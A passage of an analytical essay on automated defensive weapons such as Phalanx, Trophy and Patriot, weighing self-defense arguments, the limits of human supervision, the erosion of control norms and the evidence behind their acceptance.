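People under attack have a strong claim to defend themselves, and a weapon that only stops incoming munitions can't start a fight. But Phalanx may identify an attack only by an object's motion. A friendly jet flying home can look like an attack, and the self-defense argument doesn't justify firing at it because that wouldn't protect anyone.

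Human Rights Watch was thinking mainly of bases and ships when it called these defenses stationary, but tanks carry them toward the enemy. SIPRI reports that Israel lost far fewer armored vehicles in Gaza in 2014, when some of its tanks had Trophy, than in Lebanon in 2006. The two wars differed in other ways, so Trophy may not explain all of the improvement. If Trophy explains much of it, commanders have a good reason to send tanks into streets they would once have avoided.

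Intercepting a grenade is defensive even if the tank is taking part in an attack, and it may save the crew's lives. But the people who live in the street did not choose to have the tank there, and the crew's right to defend itself doesn't determine how much danger residents should have to accept. An army has to justify that danger by the purpose of the attack and the precautions it takes, as it would for any other weapon.

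### Short bursts and long watches

These weapons fire only briefly, but a ship may leave its gun in automatic mode for a whole watch, and a tank may keep its system on throughout a patrol. The weapon may therefore fire hours after it was switched on, when the reasons for that decision may no longer hold.

The area at risk is also larger than it first appears. Bullets from a Phalanx hit USS Missouri at roughly two to three times the gun's effective range. On land, the danger area moves with the vehicle. If it extends 30 meters around a tank, a 10-kilometer drive along a straight road sweeps it over more than 600,000 square meters, over 200 times the area it covers when the tank stands still. Each interception endangers only a small part of that ground, but nobody can predict which part.

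This reason therefore holds best for a ship in open water whose captain uses automatic mode for short periods. SIPRI gives some support for treating land differently. It reports that the naval version of Phalanx can fire at boats as well as incoming projectiles, but the land version engages only incoming projectiles because the risk of collateral damage and wrongful engagements is higher on land.

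### What supervision can still do

Bode and Watts use Sharkey's scale of human control. At one level, the program selects a target and waits for a person's approval. At the next level down, the program fires unless a person vetoes the shot in time. Bode and Watts argue that these two levels can become the same in practice, because an operator who has only moments to answer a recommendation tends to accept it.

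The argument is sound for the last few seconds of an attack, when even an alert operator can do little unless he already knows what is coming. It goes too far for a slow drone or a distant missile, where the operator has time to look. The mode also matters, because if the operator hesitates, the gun will fire in automatic mode but not in manual mode.

A person cannot supervise a single interception by a vehicle's active protection system. This creates a difficulty for Human Rights Watch, which counts a weapon as fully autonomous if its supervisor's role is so limited that the person is effectively out of the loop. An active protection system seems to meet that test. It would avoid the proposed ban only if it counts as automatic, on the grounds that it follows simple rules in a structured setting. A city street is hardly a structured setting, although a grenade's path is fairly predictable.

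What remains to the supervisor is control over the next engagement, not the present one.

### When nothing slower works

An operator has too little time to approve a shot against a grenade fired from across a street or a supersonic missile detected late. A subsonic missile allows more time, and Phalanx can fire more than one burst at it even if the operator takes two seconds to approve the shot. Boats and slow drones usually leave enough time for approval unless many arrive together.

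A navy can also gain time by intercepting the missile farther away, releasing decoys or keeping the ship out of range. An army can send the tank by another road. These choices may have serious drawbacks or be impossible in a particular battle, but a comparison that starts when the missile is two kilometers away leaves them out.

Even when automatic fire is the only way to stop a munition, the benefit may not justify the danger to other people. For example, a system might endanger twenty people in the street while probably saving the three or four in a tank. With no slower alternative, the army would give up that protection by switching the system off, but the danger to the people in the street could still be too great.

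The argument from speed also sets no limit on automation. Each faster missile strengthens it, and it already extends to software that is harder to predict than Phalanx's limits on target speed. In 2019 Vice Admiral Jon Hill, then director of the US Missile Defense Agency, said of modern missile speeds that "there's no other answer other than to leverage artificial intelligence". He may be right about the speeds, but the original case for Phalanx relied on simple criteria as well as speed, and a system that recognizes targets with a learned classifier would keep only the speed.

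### Did practice lower the standard?

Ingvild Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, argues that the use of such weapons changed what people consider acceptable. She and Watts define a norm as an understanding of what is appropriate, which can develop through practice without anyone stating it. As air defenses became faster, operators did less, and each reduction in their role looked like a technical improvement. The weapons then spread to many countries, and the operator's small role came to seem normal. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations in 2014, but mostly considered future technology. If they treat existing defenses as examples of adequate human control, they may adopt a low standard that they never openly debated.

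Bode (2025) cites her earlier article on the difference between "practice-based" norms and "public-deliberative" ones, which governments debate openly. Another article, in E-International Relations, likewise focuses less on the novelty of autonomy than on how practices that compromise human control become accepted.

The best evidence for this argument comes from Patriot, a long-range missile battery. Since 1987, American law has required an "affirmative human decision" before such ballistic missile defenses use lethal force, but nobody has defined the phrase. John Hawley, an Army researcher who worked on Patriot, said the requirement could amount to little more than "a warm body" at the controls. After Patriot's publicized success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army reduced the crews' training and experience. In 2003, a 22-year-old officer just out of training made the decision that brought down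 a British Tornado jet.

The argument is weaker for close-in weapons than for active protection systems. A standard of control can fall only if people once exercised more control over the same task. Gunners in the Second World War chose which aircraft to shoot at, so automatic fire at aircraft took that decision away from them. But no gunner ever had time to deliberate about a grenade fired from across a street, so the realistic alternative to an active protection system was a tank without one.

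Human control has not always decreased in practice, either. Operators took back the decision to fire at boats. Human Rights Watch cites a US Army publication in which an operator of the land-based Phalanx certifies each target, although it doubts how much the operator can check in the time available. These cases show that armed forces can resist extending the low standard of control accepted for missiles, but they don't refute Bode, since that standard could still influence future rules.

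### Which conditions practice has taught

One reply to Bode is that decades of use have shown when automatic fire is tolerable. The target should be fast and easy to distinguish, the surroundings should be clear, and someone should have current information and be able to switch the weapon off. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) make the related argument, in a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, that it would be a mistake to demand the same kind of human control for every weapon and use, because milder control may be enough for certain defensive systems and in very limited settings. They wrote before Bode and Watts, so they were not answering them. They did not endorse unlimited automation either, and they criticized a Dutch approach that would leave a weapon without human restraint once it is deployed, especially among civilians.

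Bode could accept most of these conditions and still object that nobody enforces them. The reply depends on armed forces learning from practice. They sometimes do, as when the US Navy introduced its weapon postures after an accident. But near misses in the 1991 war and failures in training had exposed problems with the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft, and these problems remained in 2003, when Patriot hit two friendly aircraft. A Pentagon task force later wrote that it was puzzled why nobody had summoned the resolve to fix them.

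The conditions also don't necessarily hold for other weapons, since a tank commander in a street has no equivalent of a ship captain's clear radar screen. If governments accept "defensive weapons" as a category, they may apply the navy's good experience to settings that lack the conditions behind it.

### Did acceptance follow the evidence?

Before Phalanx entered service, trials in 1975 and 1977 provided some evidence that it was effective. But the gun had no confirmed combat kill at sea until 2024, so for most of its service navies relied on it because of test results and their fear of another sinking like the Eilat's.

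Much less evidence was available about the danger to others. Nobody has published how often Phalanx would fire at friendly aircraft in realistic conditions. Its first fatal accident came three years after it entered service. By 2012, Human Rights Watch could cite three decades of use with few known accidents. But some captains kept the gun out of automatic mode because they didn't trust it near friendly aircraft, so the good record may be due as much to their caution as to the gun's target criteria.

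Armies were more hesitant about vehicle systems. They never formally acquired six of the 17 models that SIPRI counted. The United States held off for years, partly because of the risk to civilians and friendly forces. SIPRI thinks it changed course because guided missiles and rocket-propelled grenades had spread and because of Russian military activity in Eastern Europe. The Army then committed itself to Trophy before testing was complete and without public injury results for people outside the tank, so the public evidence about the risk to bystanders had not changed.

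Widespread use is poor evidence that a weapon is acceptable. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2022) notes that autonomous targeting began mostly against objects at sea and in the air, with landmines as an exception. Armies used landmines for generations before many countries agreed in 1997 to ban those designed to be set off by people. They changed their minds because mines had killed and maimed so many civilians. Doctors and aid workers could count these victims fairly easily, but an injury from an interceptor may look the same as one from the grenade it stopped.

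*Lethal Autonomous Weapons* objects that people interpret "meaningful human control" very differently, and its title suggests "meaningful human certification" as an alternative. Certification would require evidence before a weapon is accepted, but only if it covered the danger to others as well as the weapon's success. Testers would need to measure how often a ship's gun selects friendly aircraft. For a tank's system, they would need to measure injuries at different distances, including beside walls, and then limit its use to the conditions tested.
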